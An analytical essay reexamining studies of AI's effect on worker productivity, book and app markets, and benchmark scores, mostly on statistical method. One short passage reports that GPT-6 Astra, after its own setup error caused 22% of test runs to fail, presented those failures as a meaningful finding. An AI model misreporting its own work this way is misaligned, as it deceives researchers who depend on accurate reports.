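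The study can't show whether the new apps are worse or whether people haven't found them. Search results and recommendations show only a limited number of apps, and three months isn't long for an unknown one to attract users. People also have limited time to spend on their phones. If a better app replaces an old one, its users are better off even though total use stays the same.

The growing share of ignored apps does not rule out this last kind of benefit, although Demirer and colleagues argue that it does. If the share of Apple apps that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, a 50% rise in new apps is enough to keep the number that do steady, and the number of new apps at least doubled. So there are probably more new apps with a small audience than before, along with many more that have none. The figures also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account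 for much of the benefit.

Book publishing has seen a similar surge, with better data on the value to readers. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) report in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that monthly book releases on Amazon tripled between 2022 and late 2025. On average, new books received fewer ratings, sold worse and earned fewer stars.

Some of the new books are AI-written, at least in part. Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026) quotes the results of AI-detection software that the researchers ran on over 50,000 titles. The software flagged almost none of the books published up to 2022, but 30% of those from 2023, 45% from 2024 and over 60% during 2025. The flagged books had far fewer readers than the rest, although the gap narrowed between 2023 and 2025.

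Readers aren't necessarily worse off when the average book gets worse, because they don't have to read the average book. Suppose the number of books released each month doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, with the same mix of good and bad. The old 100th-best book would now rank about 200th, so the new 100th-best book would be better than the old one. If the mix also gets worse, the new 100th-best book could be better or worse than the old one, depending on which change has the larger effect.

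*How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports no significant change in quality among the top 100 new books in each category and month. Below the top 100, the book at a given rank was better than before. Authors who were publishing before language models arrived still wrote much of the higher-quality work, while newcomers mostly added books that few people read.

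"Better" here mainly means that more people rated the book, after adjusting for how long it had been on sale. This measures popularity, and the researchers have since changed "Quality" to "Usage" in the paper's title. The measure could also miss an improvement among the leading books. Readers have limited time, so if all of those books got better at once, the number of ratings might not change.

The researchers also estimated consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay. NBER reports that the lower average quality would have cut this surplus by 13% if the number of books had stayed the same. But the number of books grew from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, and the surplus rose by about 5%. At the peak rate of publication, the surplus would rise by about 10%.

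These estimates depend heavily on the method. In January 2026, *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* predicted a long-run gain of a quarter to a half. By May, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI books had raised consumer surplus by 7% in 2025, and they now describe the gain as modest. The exact number isn't reliable, but three times as many books clearly haven't brought close to three times the value.

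This evidence doesn't show that AI makes a given author's books worse. Most of the gap in readership between AI books and others exists because authors with low sales were much more likely to start using AI. Established authors have published more since language models arrived, while still writing about as many books without AI as before.

Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace for images and found that AI raised the quality and variety of what people bought. But the new images also displaced ones made without AI, so buyers seem to have gained partly at the expense of artists who work without it.

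## Does earnings per minute measure value?

Earnings per minute could mislead as a measure of value, because a worker who finishes accepted tasks faster earns more per minute whether or not the client gains anything. Counting books has a similar problem, since three times as many books did not give readers three times the value.

It's also unclear how much earnings rose. Merali reports that AI raised earnings per minute by 81% and total earnings per minute by 146% in the experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers. Both percentages depend heavily on the averaging method and the denominator. The alternative figures below are new calculations from Merali's published tables.

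### How the average favours fast submissions

Accepted tasks took an average of 1,600 seconds without AI and 1,499 seconds with it, a fall of 6%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% less time to 9% more. Yet average earnings per minute rose by 50% in the same raw data, from $0.98 to $1.47.

Pay per minute rose 50%, although time fell only 6% and base pay was always $15 per task. This happened because Merali, as in the translation experiment, calculated pay per minute for each submission and then averaged those rates. That method gives very fast submissions a lot of weight.

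| | One takes 10 minutes, the other 40 | One takes 5 minutes, the other 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker's earnings per minute | $1.50 and $0.38 | $3.00 and $0.33 |
| Average of the two rates | $0.94 | $1.67 |
| Total pay divided by total minutes | $0.60 | $0.60 |

Both pairs finish two tasks in 50 minutes of work, but the average rate is 78% higher for the pair with the 5-minute worker.

Something similar must have happened in the experiment. Dividing $15 by the average time gives $0.56 a minute without AI and $0.60 with it. Merali's average earnings per minute are about 1.7 times the first figure and 2.5 times the second. So AI seems to have helped some people finish very quickly, while others saved little or no time.

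Merali's regressions on release date show the same gap. The regression for time uses logarithms, which measure proportional changes and limit the influence of extreme values. It implies that a model released two years after ChatGPT cuts task time by 16%, which alone would raise earnings per minute by 19%. The matching regression for earnings implies a rise of about 47%.

A bigger experiment wouldn't have closed this gap. *Ratio Estimation in SIMS Analysis* (2011), a paper on a laboratory technique that counts ions, shows that an average of individual ratios is too high and that averaging more of them doesn't reduce the bias. Dividing one total by another also gives a slightly biased result, but that bias shrinks with more data.

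The choice of average can change whether AI appears to save time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) constructs an example where AI slows people down on short tasks and speeds them up on long ones. Tasks take 21% longer with AI if you average the individual time ratios, but total hours fall by 10%. Lijo recommends comparing total hours, because a manager usually wants to know how many hours AI saved. The difference can be smaller in real data. When Lijo reanalysed METR's early-2025 experiment with software developers, the slowdown from AI was 19% or 24%, depending on the method.

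Averaging individual rates can be useful, though. Companies that test changes to their websites can likewise divide total clicks by total page views or average each visitor's click rate. In *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019) give an example in which a change lowers the first figure from 64% to 54% but raises the second from 50% to 67%. They consider both useful, since the second gives every visitor equal weight.

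Averaging visitors' rates gives everyone equal weight, which for earnings per minute increases the influence of the extreme cases, people who spent hardly any time. Some researchers prefer this average because it stops a few very heavy users, such as bots, from dominating the result, but here the same concern about extreme cases is a reason against it.

The better average for measuring throughput depends on why some submissions were so fast. Suppose one pair of workers always takes 5 and 45 minutes per task, another pair always takes 10 and 40, and the employer keeps them all busy. The first pair finishes about 13.3 tasks an hour and the second finishes 7.5. The first pair is 78% more productive, so the average of individual rates is right. But if every worker is sometimes fast and sometimes slow, both pairs finish the same amount of work over a long day, and total time is the better guide.

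Some people are surely faster than others, and some tasks just go well. Merali's data can't separate these cases, because over 500 participants produced only 479 tasks with a grade above zero, or about one each. My best estimate from the tables is that throughput rose by somewhere between the 7% that average time implies and the 50% rise in average earnings per minute.

### What the gain is a percentage of

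In the raw data, earnings per minute rise by 50% and total earnings per minute by 71%, well below the 81% and 146% that Merali reports. The averaging method is the same here, and the difference comes mainly from the baseline.

Merali uses a regression that adjusts for profession and task, which is sensible because people with AI might have received easier tasks by chance. The adjustment raises the effect of AI only slightly, from $0.49 to $0.56 a minute. Merali then divides the $0.56 by the regression's constant, $0.69.

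In a regression like this, the constant is the estimated earnings per minute for people without AI in one reference category of profession and task. The average for everyone without AI was $0.98. Suppose people without AI earn $0.50 a minute on one task and $1.50 on another, and AI adds $0.50 to both. The average rises by 50%, from $1.00 to $1.50. Dividing the same $0.50 gain by the lower-paying task's rate of $0.50 would give 100%.

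The 146% gain is especially uncertain because it comes from dividing $1.06 by a constant of $0.73, which has a standard error of $0.51. The constant's 95% confidence interval runs from below zero to about $1.72. At $1.72 the gain would be 62%, and as the constant approaches zero the percentage grows without limit.

| Comparison | Earnings per minute | Total earnings per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted gain, divided by the constant | 81% | 146% |
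| Raw gain, divided by the raw average without AI | 50% | 71% |
| Adjusted gain, divided by the adjusted average without AI | About 60% | About 83% |

The top row gives the gain in the reference category only if AI adds the same number of dollars on every task. The middle row compares what the two groups actually earned. The bottom row estimates how their earnings would compare if both groups had the same mix of tasks, which is probably what most readers want to know.

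Merali doesn't report the adjusted averages for that last comparison, but they can be estimated from the tables. Given that about two-thirds of the accepted tasks came from people with AI, people without AI would have averaged about $0.94 in base pay and $1.27 in total pay per minute on the same mix of tasks.

This doesn't change the gains in dollars, which are clearly larger than chance would explain. Grades are much less sensitive to the choice. The raw average grades are 3.61 without AI and 4.17 with it, so the gain is still close to 0.6 points.

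### How much of the gain came from quality

Merali attributes 53% of the $1.06 rise in total earnings per minute to speed and 47% to quality. He counts the $0.56 rise in base pay as speed and the $0.50 rise in bonuses as quality.

But bonus pay per minute also rises when people finish work that earns a bonus faster. In the earlier example, where task time falls from 25 minutes to 20 and 30% of submissions still earn the bonus, base pay rises by 15 cents a minute and bonus pay by 4.5 cents. Under Merali's method, 23% of the combined gain would be attributed to quality, although the work is no better.

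A fairer calculation starts from the raw averages and splits the bonus money into the part due to how fast people worked and the part due to how often they earned the bonus.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay per minute | $0.98 | $1.47 |
| Bonus pay per minute | $0.36 | $0.82 |
| Total pay per minute | $1.34 | $2.30 |
| Bonus pay as a share of base pay | 37% | 56% |

Since the bonus equals the base pay, the last row shows how often people earned it, with faster submissions counting for more. Total pay per minute is then

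base pay per minute × (1 + bonus share)

and the total gain is about $0.96. There are two ways to divide it:

- **Change speed first.** With base pay at $1.47 and the bonus share still at 37%, total pay is $2.01, a gain of $0.67. Raising the bonus share to 56% adds the other $0.28, so quality accounts for 30%.
- **Change quality first.** With base pay still at $0.98 and the bonus share at 56%, total pay is $1.53, a gain of $0.19. Quality accounts for 20%, and the increase in speed supplies the rest.

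The order matters because a higher bonus share brings in more money per minute when people work faster. Neither order is more correct, so 20% to 30% is a reasonable range. Adjusting for the mix of tasks shifts the range only slightly, to 18% to 29%.

Quality may still have been important. Speed accounts for most of the gain in average earnings per minute partly because very fast submissions have so much influence on that average. Merali doesn't report the plain share of tasks that earned the bonus. If that share also rose from 37% to 56%, average pay per task would rise from $20.50 to $23.37, and pay per minute of total working time would rise by 22%. About two-thirds of that smaller gain would come from quality.

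### The projection for the US economy

Merali also uses earnings per minute to project that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over the next decade. The calculation is

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.199

where 0.199 is the share of tasks in the economy that AI could affect, 1.751 is the average productivity gain on those tasks, and 0.57 is labour's share of their cost.

Merali gets the 1.751 by starting with the 81% gain in earnings per minute and assuming that better models cut task time by another 8% a year. After five years, the midpoint of the decade, the gain is 1.813 / 0.92⁵ − 1 = 1.751, or 175%.

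This projection is based on throughput alone and leaves out the quality of the accepted work. Merali describes omitting the bonuses as conservative, which is true if better work is worth more. But 81% is a high estimate of the throughput gain. Starting with the raw 50% gain gives a projection of about 14.5%, and starting with the 7% implied by average time gives about 7%.

The 175% figure also doesn't fit the formula, which comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). That paper estimates economy-wide gains from the fraction of tasks affected and the average cost saving on each, and a cost saving can't exceed 100%. If 175% is the increase in workers' speed, they become 2.75 times as fast and the labour cost of a task falls by 64%.

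The distinction hardly matters for small changes, but it does for large ones. If AI halves the time for a task, output per hour rises by 100% and the labour cost falls by 50%. Some economists instead use the logarithm of the change, which gives 69% here. The table applies all three measures to the same starting gains.

| Starting gain in throughput | Using the rise in output per hour, as Merali does | Using the logarithm | Using the cost saving |
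|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 19.9% | 11.5% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 14.5% | 9.3% | 6.4% |
| 7% | 7.0% | 5.5% | 4.3% |

The yearly improvement of 8% is also too high for this purpose, because it includes part of the benefit of having any AI, which the starting gain already counts. Using data from AI users alone, Merali estimates an improvement of about 4.8% a year from growth in training compute. With that rate and Merali's formula, the three projections fall to about 15%, 10% and 4%. The slower rate is imprecise too, and it may miss improvements that don't come from extra compute.

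Two of Merali's other assumptions also matter. Acemoglu's calculation includes a fourth factor for whether automating a task is worth the cost, and Merali assumes it always is because running a model is cheap compared with professional wages. Merali also applies results from nine office tasks to everything AI could affect, although AI had no clear effect on earnings in the agentic tasks among those nine.

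A projection by the AI company Anthropic shows how much the treatment of quality can matter. Anthropic used the logarithm of the time saved in 100,000 conversations with its model, Claude, to estimate that the models of the time could add 1.8% a year to US labour productivity if everyone adopted them over a decade. Claude estimated the times, and the estimates left out any time people spent checking its work outside the conversation.

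The Decoder reports that Anthropic (2026) later reduced this projected gain by between a third and almost half, to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points, after accounting for how often Claude succeeded at the tasks. The same correction would be small for Merali's projection, because graders rejected fewer than 5% of submissions. But they accepted anything with a grade of at least 2 out of 7, which is a low standard for useful work.

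### When a client's value follows pay

Despite these problems, there is a good case for measuring earnings per minute. Merali registered earnings per hour as a main outcome about a week before the experiment was due to start, so it wasn't picked later for giving an impressive result. (The paper cites a different registration number, which belongs to Merali's earlier translation experiment.) The full analysis plan isn't public, so readers can't easily check whether Merali also chose the averaging method and baseline in advance.

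Pay also reflects what buyers reward, since many clients pay a fixed price for acceptable work and more for work they really like. Participants had to balance speed and quality because their own pay depended on both. A grade alone doesn't capture that balance because it leaves out how long the work took.

Asking people about value instead also has problems. Most of the user ratings that Imai and colleagues studied didn't reliably reflect what a session cost. METR examined seven survey respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from only two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

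Earnings per minute measures the worker's gain more directly than the client's. If a freelancer finishes a $15 memo in 10 minutes instead of 40, the client pays the same price for the same memo and gets it half an hour sooner. The freelancer receives most of the benefit unless competition later pushes the price down. An employer who pays by the hour gains immediately if the worker has other useful work to do.

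Earnings per minute should track value to the client fairly closely when each extra piece of work is worth about as much as the last and the client can easily tell whether a piece is acceptable. For example, if a shop needs thousands of short product descriptions that only have to be clear and accurate, someone who writes them twice as fast provides about twice as much value per hour.

The link is weaker when AI leads people to do more of their less important work. METR gives the example of a researcher who quickly builds an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but adds little to the project. One of the seven respondents seemed to have AI agents completing an impressive amount of work, but METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity than in value.

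Pay per minute can be most misleading when a reviewer misses errors. Lijo describes two analysts who use AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and hands it in after six minutes. If a client accepts both briefs and pays $15 for each, the careful analyst earns $0.44 a minute and the careless one earns $2.50.

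Lijo suggests judging whether such a time saving is worthwhile by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. The result is how long each extra error can take to deal with before it cancels out the saving. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each of those errors takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

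The same calculation works for the business case in the Boston Consulting Group experiment. GPT-4 saved consultants seven minutes but lowered the share of correct answers from 84% to 71%, so the time saved outweighed the errors only if each extra wrong answer did less harm than losing about 54 minutes of a consultant's time. A wrong recommendation to a real client would probably do far more harm than that.

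In Merali's experiment, grades rose along with speed, so there was no obvious trade-off of this kind. But AI saved only 1.7 minutes per task on average. If it also caused one extra error per hundred tasks that the graders missed, and that error took three hours to fix, the whole time saving would be lost.

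## Has assisted quality stopped rising with better models?

As models got bigger, their own answers to Merali's office tasks earned higher grades, but the work of people using them did not. The grades for assisted work come from only 167 pieces of work on the five non-agentic tasks. They are fairly good evidence that assisted work improved more slowly than the models did, but much weaker evidence that it didn't improve at all.

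### How flat the line is

Grades among these AI users changed by −0.03 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.155. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.33 to +0.27 points.

The top of that interval, 0.27 points per tenfold step, would be a large effect. The thirteen models seem to span about three such steps, which would add up to 0.8 points between the smallest and the largest, close to the whole average gain from having AI on these tasks (0.82 points). Merali writes that the scaling law for quality "completely disappears" (p ≈ 0.85), but a high p-value only means that the data are consistent with a flat line, and they are also consistent with quite a few sloping ones.

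The experiment was in fact unlikely to detect anything but a steep rise. The chances below follow from the standard error.

| True rise in assisted grades per tenfold step | Chance of a statistically significant result |
|---|---|
| 0.10 points | About 10% |
| 0.25 points, as among translators | About 36% |
| 0.51 points, as for AI alone | About 91% |

The experiment would have needed about 500 pieces of non-agentic work from AI users to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise like the translators'. It did have a good chance of detecting a rise in the quality of assisted work that matched the models' own improvement.

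AI-only grades rose by 0.51 points per tenfold step, with a standard error of 0.157. One slope can be significant and another not without the two being clearly different, so they need testing against each other. The gap and its standard error are

0.51 − (−0.03) = 0.54

√(0.155² + 0.157²) ≈ 0.22

The gap is about 2.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.014), with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 1.0 points, so assisted work probably lags behind the models. On the central estimates, none of the models' improvement carried over to the finished work, though about half of it did at the top of the interval for assisted work.

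This test slightly overstates the significance of the gap because it treats every graded answer as independent. About ten of the AI-only answers came from each model, and a model that happens to suit these tasks will do well on most of its ten. If this clustering made the AI-only standard error 50% larger, the gap would fall to 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual cut-off for significance.

The averages for individual models are even less certain. Each is based on about 13 pieces of assisted work and has a margin of error of roughly one point either way, so a chart of the thirteen averages can easily look flat or sloped by chance. One unusual model at the end of the range can also change the slope. If people using the largest model had scored a point higher on average, the slope would have been around +0.1.

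The four agentic tasks give some support for a flat trend. Their slope among AI users was −0.02, with a standard error of 0.19. Averaging the slopes for the two kinds of task, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives an interval from −0.26 to +0.21. But a text chat with little access to tools couldn't do much of the agentic work, so better models may have had little chance to raise those grades.

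### Two comparisons behind one claim

The experiment's significant result for speed and its flat result for grades come from different comparisons, although people often sum them up together by saying that better models made work faster without making it better. Merali's yearly trends compare models by release date and include the people without AI, while the flat grade line compares models by training compute among AI users only.

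Here are both comparisons for the same non-agentic tasks:

| | Per year of release date, including people without AI | Per tenfold step in compute, AI users only |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | 10.7% less (p ≈ 0.02) | 5% less (p ≈ 0.49) |
| Earnings per minute | $0.34 more (p ≈ 0.002) | $0.11 more (p ≈ 0.55) |
| Grade | 0.38 points higher (p < 0.001) | 0.03 points lower (p ≈ 0.85) |

Speed and quality both improve with later model release dates, and the evidence is stronger for quality. Neither shows a clear trend with compute. You can conclude that speed rises and quality doesn't only by combining the speed result for release date with the quality result for compute.

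The evidence for a speed gain is still weak when the agentic tasks are included. Across all nine tasks, the trends by compute for time and for earnings per minute both have p-values of about 0.3. On the non-agentic tasks, adjusting for participants' backgrounds reduces the time saving per tenfold increase in compute from 5% to 1%.

The trends by release date look more impressive, but they are close to what we'd see if all thirteen models were equally good. Suppose having any AI raises an outcome by a fixed amount J, whichever model a person gets. With the people without AI at month zero, a straight line fitted through everyone then has the slope

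J·(1 − a)·m / [s² + (1 − a)·m²]

where a is the share of work done with AI, m is the average release month of the models, counted from November 2022, and s² is the variance of those months.

About two-thirds of the work came from AI users. If release dates were spread evenly from Llama 2 in July 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, m is 20.5 and s² is about 52. Putting in the average gains from having AI gives these results:

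| | Gain from any AI | Monthly trend if all models were equally good | Monthly trend in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per minute | $0.56 | $0.020 | $0.019 |
| Total earnings per minute | $1.06 | $0.038 | $0.037 |
| Grade on non-agentic tasks | 0.82 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

The match is very close, and other plausible spreads of release dates change the middle column only slightly. So the reported gain of $14 an hour per year of model progress could come entirely from the difference between having AI and not having it.

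That doesn't prove the models were equally good. In a line fitted this way, only about a quarter of the weight comes from differences between models, and the rest comes from the contrast with people who had no AI, so a real improvement from one model to the next would barely show. A much better test would fit time and grades to release date among AI users alone, but none of Merali's tables includes this.

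Without that test, the experiment doesn't establish that newer models made people faster, so speed and quality may not have diverged.

### Why translators' grades rose

In the translation experiment, by contrast, having access to AI at all made little difference to grades, but having a better model made a clear difference.

| | Translation | Non-agentic office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade with AI | 4.71 | About 4.35 |
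| Gain in grade from any AI, adjusted for task | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Change in grade per tenfold step in compute | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| The same change in standard deviations | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Graded pieces of assisted work | 1,391 | 167 |
| Bonus threshold | 6 | 5 |

The translation slopes for time and grades include only people with AI, as does the flat office line. The jump from no AI to any AI therefore can't have inflated the slopes.

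The small gain from having any AI is the less certain part of the translation result, because only about 22 translators worked without a model. The unadjusted gain is 0.20 points, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.48. The office workers still probably gained more from having AI than the translators did, since the two groups' adjusted gains differ by 0.58 points, or 2.4 standard errors.

The two experiments agree more closely on speed than their headline figures suggest. Merali reports that translators saved 12.3% of their time per tenfold step, about twice the office estimate of 6%. But the office estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, and the same kind of regression gives 9% for translation. Chance could easily explain the remaining difference. The time saving in the office experiment may well have been real too, but the experiment had too few participants to confirm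 it.

The grades are harder to reconcile. The translators' slope of 0.25 points is just inside the office interval, which ends at 0.27, but in standard deviations their slope is 0.18, just above the office interval's upper end of about 0.16. A test of the difference between the two slopes gives a p-value of about 0.08 in points and 0.03 in standard deviations.

Neither points nor standard deviations are clearly the right unit. A point on a memo may not represent the same improvement as a point on a translation. Standard deviations depend on how noisy the grading is, and averaging three graders' marks, as Merali did for translations, removes some of the noise. The slopes probably differ, but one more experiment could overturn that conclusion.

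#### Sample size

The translation estimate is nearly five times as precise as the one for non-agentic office work. Having eight times as many graded pieces accounts for a factor of about 2.9. Most of the rest comes from the translation grades being more predictable. Language, text and model size explained almost half of their variation, while the matching regression for office work explained about 5%.

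The standard error is somewhat too small, because each translator did five tasks and a good translator tends to do well on all of them. But even if it were twice as large, the rise in translators' grades would be almost four standard errors from zero.

The small sample explains why the office interval is wide, but not why it is centred near zero. If the true office slope were 0.25, an estimate of −0.03 or lower would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so chance is a possible explanation but not the best one.

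#### Grading and pay

Poor grading is also an unlikely cause. Office graders used the same criteria for AI-only answers and gave the best models averages above 6, so they were evidently able to recognise better work and willing to reward it. Random disagreement between graders would widen the interval but not flatten the line.

Pay could matter more. Merali suggests that users settle for a fixed level of quality, and the bonus gave office workers no financial reason to go beyond 5. Translators needed a 6 to earn it, so they had more to gain from improving good work. The lower threshold might explain why few office workers aimed for a 7, but not why their average was below 5.

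A bonus could still keep the average grade flat if some people stopped at exactly 5 and others did badly whichever model they used. Merali's tables give only averages and regression results, so they can't show whether grades bunched at 5.

#### The task and the people doing it

The most plausible reason for the difference is the kind of work. Translators can check a draft against the original, and when a better model fixes an awkward phrase, the fix usually stays unless the translator deliberately undoes it. Someone using a model to write a strategy memo may choose a different recommendation from the model's, give it only part of the background, or cut an argument whose value isn't obvious.

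The translators may also have been better at using AI. They rated their ability with AI translation tools at 4.18 out of 5, while the office workers rated theirs with AI tools in general at 3.56. The translators also used their assigned model for five tasks, while the office experiment produced about one graded task per person. But self-ratings from two different professions are a poor measure of skill, and both groups practised before the tasks that counted.

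How good the weaker models were compared with their users could also matter. On the office tasks, even those models wrote answers about as good as the answers of people working alone. If the weaker translation models were still well below a professional's level, each improvement would have removed errors that translators would otherwise have had to find and fix. Grades would then rise until the models became better than the translators, and might level off after that.

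Grades for unedited machine translations would test this idea, but Merali's translation paper reports none. Without them, the translation result is less encouraging than it looks. If AI-only translations improved by 0.5 points per tenfold step, as the office answers did, then translators also passed on only about half of the improvement. Both experiments would then show a loss of quality, though of different sizes.

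### What newer models can do alone

This evidence covers models up to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so workers can now get better drafts than any in either experiment.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, shows part of that progress. It has 1,320 tasks, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. Patwardhan and colleagues reported the original results in 2025, covering 220 of the tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. Scores for OpenAI's leading models had risen roughly linearly over time.

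*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that by February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of its comparisons with professionals' work. It won 60% and tied in 14%, so the graders preferred the professional's work about a quarter of the time.

More recent scores depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Mercor, which develops AI benchmarks, reports results for later models on GDPval's public tasks and on its own extended version.

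| Model | Public tasks | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

The model that scores lowest on the public tasks scores highest on the extended version. The extended tasks may be harder, or developers may have tuned some models to tasks like the public ones. Either way, a high public score may be a poor guide to the quality of the draft a worker will get on a new assignment.

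GDPval tasks are also unusually easy to start, because the prompt and attached files contain all the context. The model answers only once. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance got worse when they supplied less context. Brand and Burnham point out that real work involves going back and forth to settle what the client wants, often with many irrelevant files to sort through. Another benchmark they reviewed, APEX-Agents, deliberately includes irrelevant files, and the best score on it at the time was 30%. The two benchmarks also differ in subject and scoring, so the irrelevant files may not explain the whole difference in scores.

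Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, which is closer to an ordinary job. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%, which still counted as a failed task.

Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, and a reader who saw only the final write-up could easily have believed it.

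Hong's November round included the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which also fell short of the employee standard.

These results are consistent with the AI-only grades above 6 in Merali's experiment. A model can write an excellent 300-word memo from a brief that contains every fact it needs and still do badly when it has to work out which facts matter.

Training compute is a rough measure of progress. On GDPval, setting GPT-5 to reason for longer raised its score by up to 6 percentage points with no change in training, and better instructions raised the rate at which graders preferred its work by about 5 points. Ranking models by compute misses such differences, which could make a real trend in assisted grades harder to see. But AI-only grades still rose clearly with compute, so this alone can't explain why assisted grades didn't.

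### What AI-only tests leave out

Neither GDPval nor Epoch's test measures what a person would hand in after working with the model. The GDPval paper estimates how much time and money experts could save with AI, but it calculates this from scenarios. In the main scenario, an expert asks the model for an answer, checks it, tries again if it isn't good enough, and does the task by hand if necessary.

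That scenario assumes the expert recognises a satisfactory answer and leaves it alone. In the office experiment, participants with the strongest models apparently didn't do this reliably, since their grades were well below what those models achieved alone. The scenario may describe a sensible way to work, but it isn't evidence that people work that way.

Epoch's results could mean either that assisted quality is still rising with better models or that it has stopped. The models' work still falls short of the staff's standard, so employees have plenty to correct. If people improve weak drafts and make strong ones worse, as Merali suggests, editing by Epoch's staff should still help.

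But better drafts might not raise the quality of what Epoch publishes. Its staff would reject or revise any work below their standard, whether a person or a model wrote it. If they stop revising once a piece meets that standard, its final quality will stay about the same, and a better model will only reduce the number of corrections. A flat line would then mean that the quality check is working, and the benefit would appear as saved time.

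This has already happened with one task, basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues dropped it from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it. The charts only had to be as good as before for automation to be worthwhile.

### Tests of people and models together

Some researchers have called for "centaur" evaluations, which measure what people and AI achieve together. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that covers both augmenting people's work and automating it. Such a benchmark could show whether the models best at replacing a worker are also best at helping one.

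Merali is building a more direct follow-up called ECONbench. A standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts will do standard tasks each time a company releases a major model. No results seem to be public yet. Merali also plans similar experiments on machine-learning research and scientific work that takes several days, where a user has many more chances to improve or damage the model's output.

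A standing panel could solve much of the precision problem. In the office experiment, different people used different models, so differences in their skill added a lot of noise. Comparing the same people's work from one model to the next removes much of that noise.

It also creates a new difficulty. Panel members will get better at using AI and at the tasks themselves, so if grades rise over two years, practice could be the reason. ECONbench could check this by randomly giving some members an older model in each round. Grading the models' own answers to the same tasks would show how much of each improvement in the models carries over to the members' finished work.

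## Is the limit skill, effort or the way people work with the model?

In Merali's office experiment, the strongest models wrote answers that scored 5 to 6 out of 7, but people using those models averaged about 4.3. Saving effort alone can't explain the gap, because people who only wanted to finish quickly would have handed in the model's answer and received its grade.

If those averages are right, something else must have gone wrong. People may have edited good drafts badly, failed to see that the model's version was better than their own, asked the model for fragments without giving it the whole task, or hardly used the model. Each problem would leave different evidence.

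| Explanation | Chat logs | Time spent after the model's reply | Grades with a strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving effort alone | Whole task, one reply | Almost none | Same as the draft |
| Harmful editing | Whole task, complete draft | Long | Below the draft, and lower the more people change |
| Not recognising better work | Complete draft, which the person rejects or overrules | Short or long | Below the draft, mostly where person and model disagree |
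| Asking for fragments | Narrow questions, missing background | Long, because the person writes most of the text | Between unaided work and the draft |
| Not using the model | Few messages or none | As long as without AI | Same as unaided work |

Merali provided the models through a website that could monitor how people used them, so the chat logs might answer much of this question. The average grades alone rule out some simple answers. Suppose some people handed in the model's draft unchanged and everyone else ignored the model and scored 3.5, the average without AI. If the drafts scored 6, only a third of people would have to hand them in to produce an average of 4.35, and if the drafts scored 5, a little over half would.

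But that can't explain the results for the weakest models. Their drafts were worth about 3.5 too, so no mix of untouched drafts and unaided work could average 4.3. People must have added something to those drafts, or got ideas from the model that improved their own writing.

### Leaving the draft unused

Some people don't want a model to write for them. In the user study in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), 55 people could use a language model for an essay, and the researchers deliberately avoided steering how they used it. Twelve refused to let it generate their essay. The researchers classified only 28 participants as influenced by the model.

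People behave differently when they are given a complete draft. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines a tool that writes cover letters for workers bidding for jobs. Among the weaker writers, 68% spent less than a minute on average editing the tool's letters, compared with 51% of the stronger writers. Workers submitted only about 5% of bids five minutes or more after the tool produced the draft.

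Most of these workers behaved roughly as people trying to save effort would, though a cover letter is a smaller task than a strategy memo and someone bidding for many jobs has good reason to hurry. Merali's participants started with a chat window and had to ask for a draft, which may be why fewer of them seem to have got one.

People can also use a model heavily without copying it, as Riedl and Weidmann found with multiple-choice questions.

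### Editing good work until it is worse

*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest look at how people edit a finished AI draft. For 45 published computer science papers, some experts edited the original abstract and others edited an AI-written one. All of them had a financial incentive to produce a version that at least two expert reviewers would accept.

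Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, then analysed the keystrokes from 869 of these editing sessions. They scored the text before and after each burst of editing on 25 automatic measures, covering features such as sentence structure and how clearly a sentence shows who is doing what. Editing improved the weakest passages and tended to make the strongest ones worse. The AI abstracts became more economical but less clear about who was doing what, and did not change significantly on the other three dimensions.

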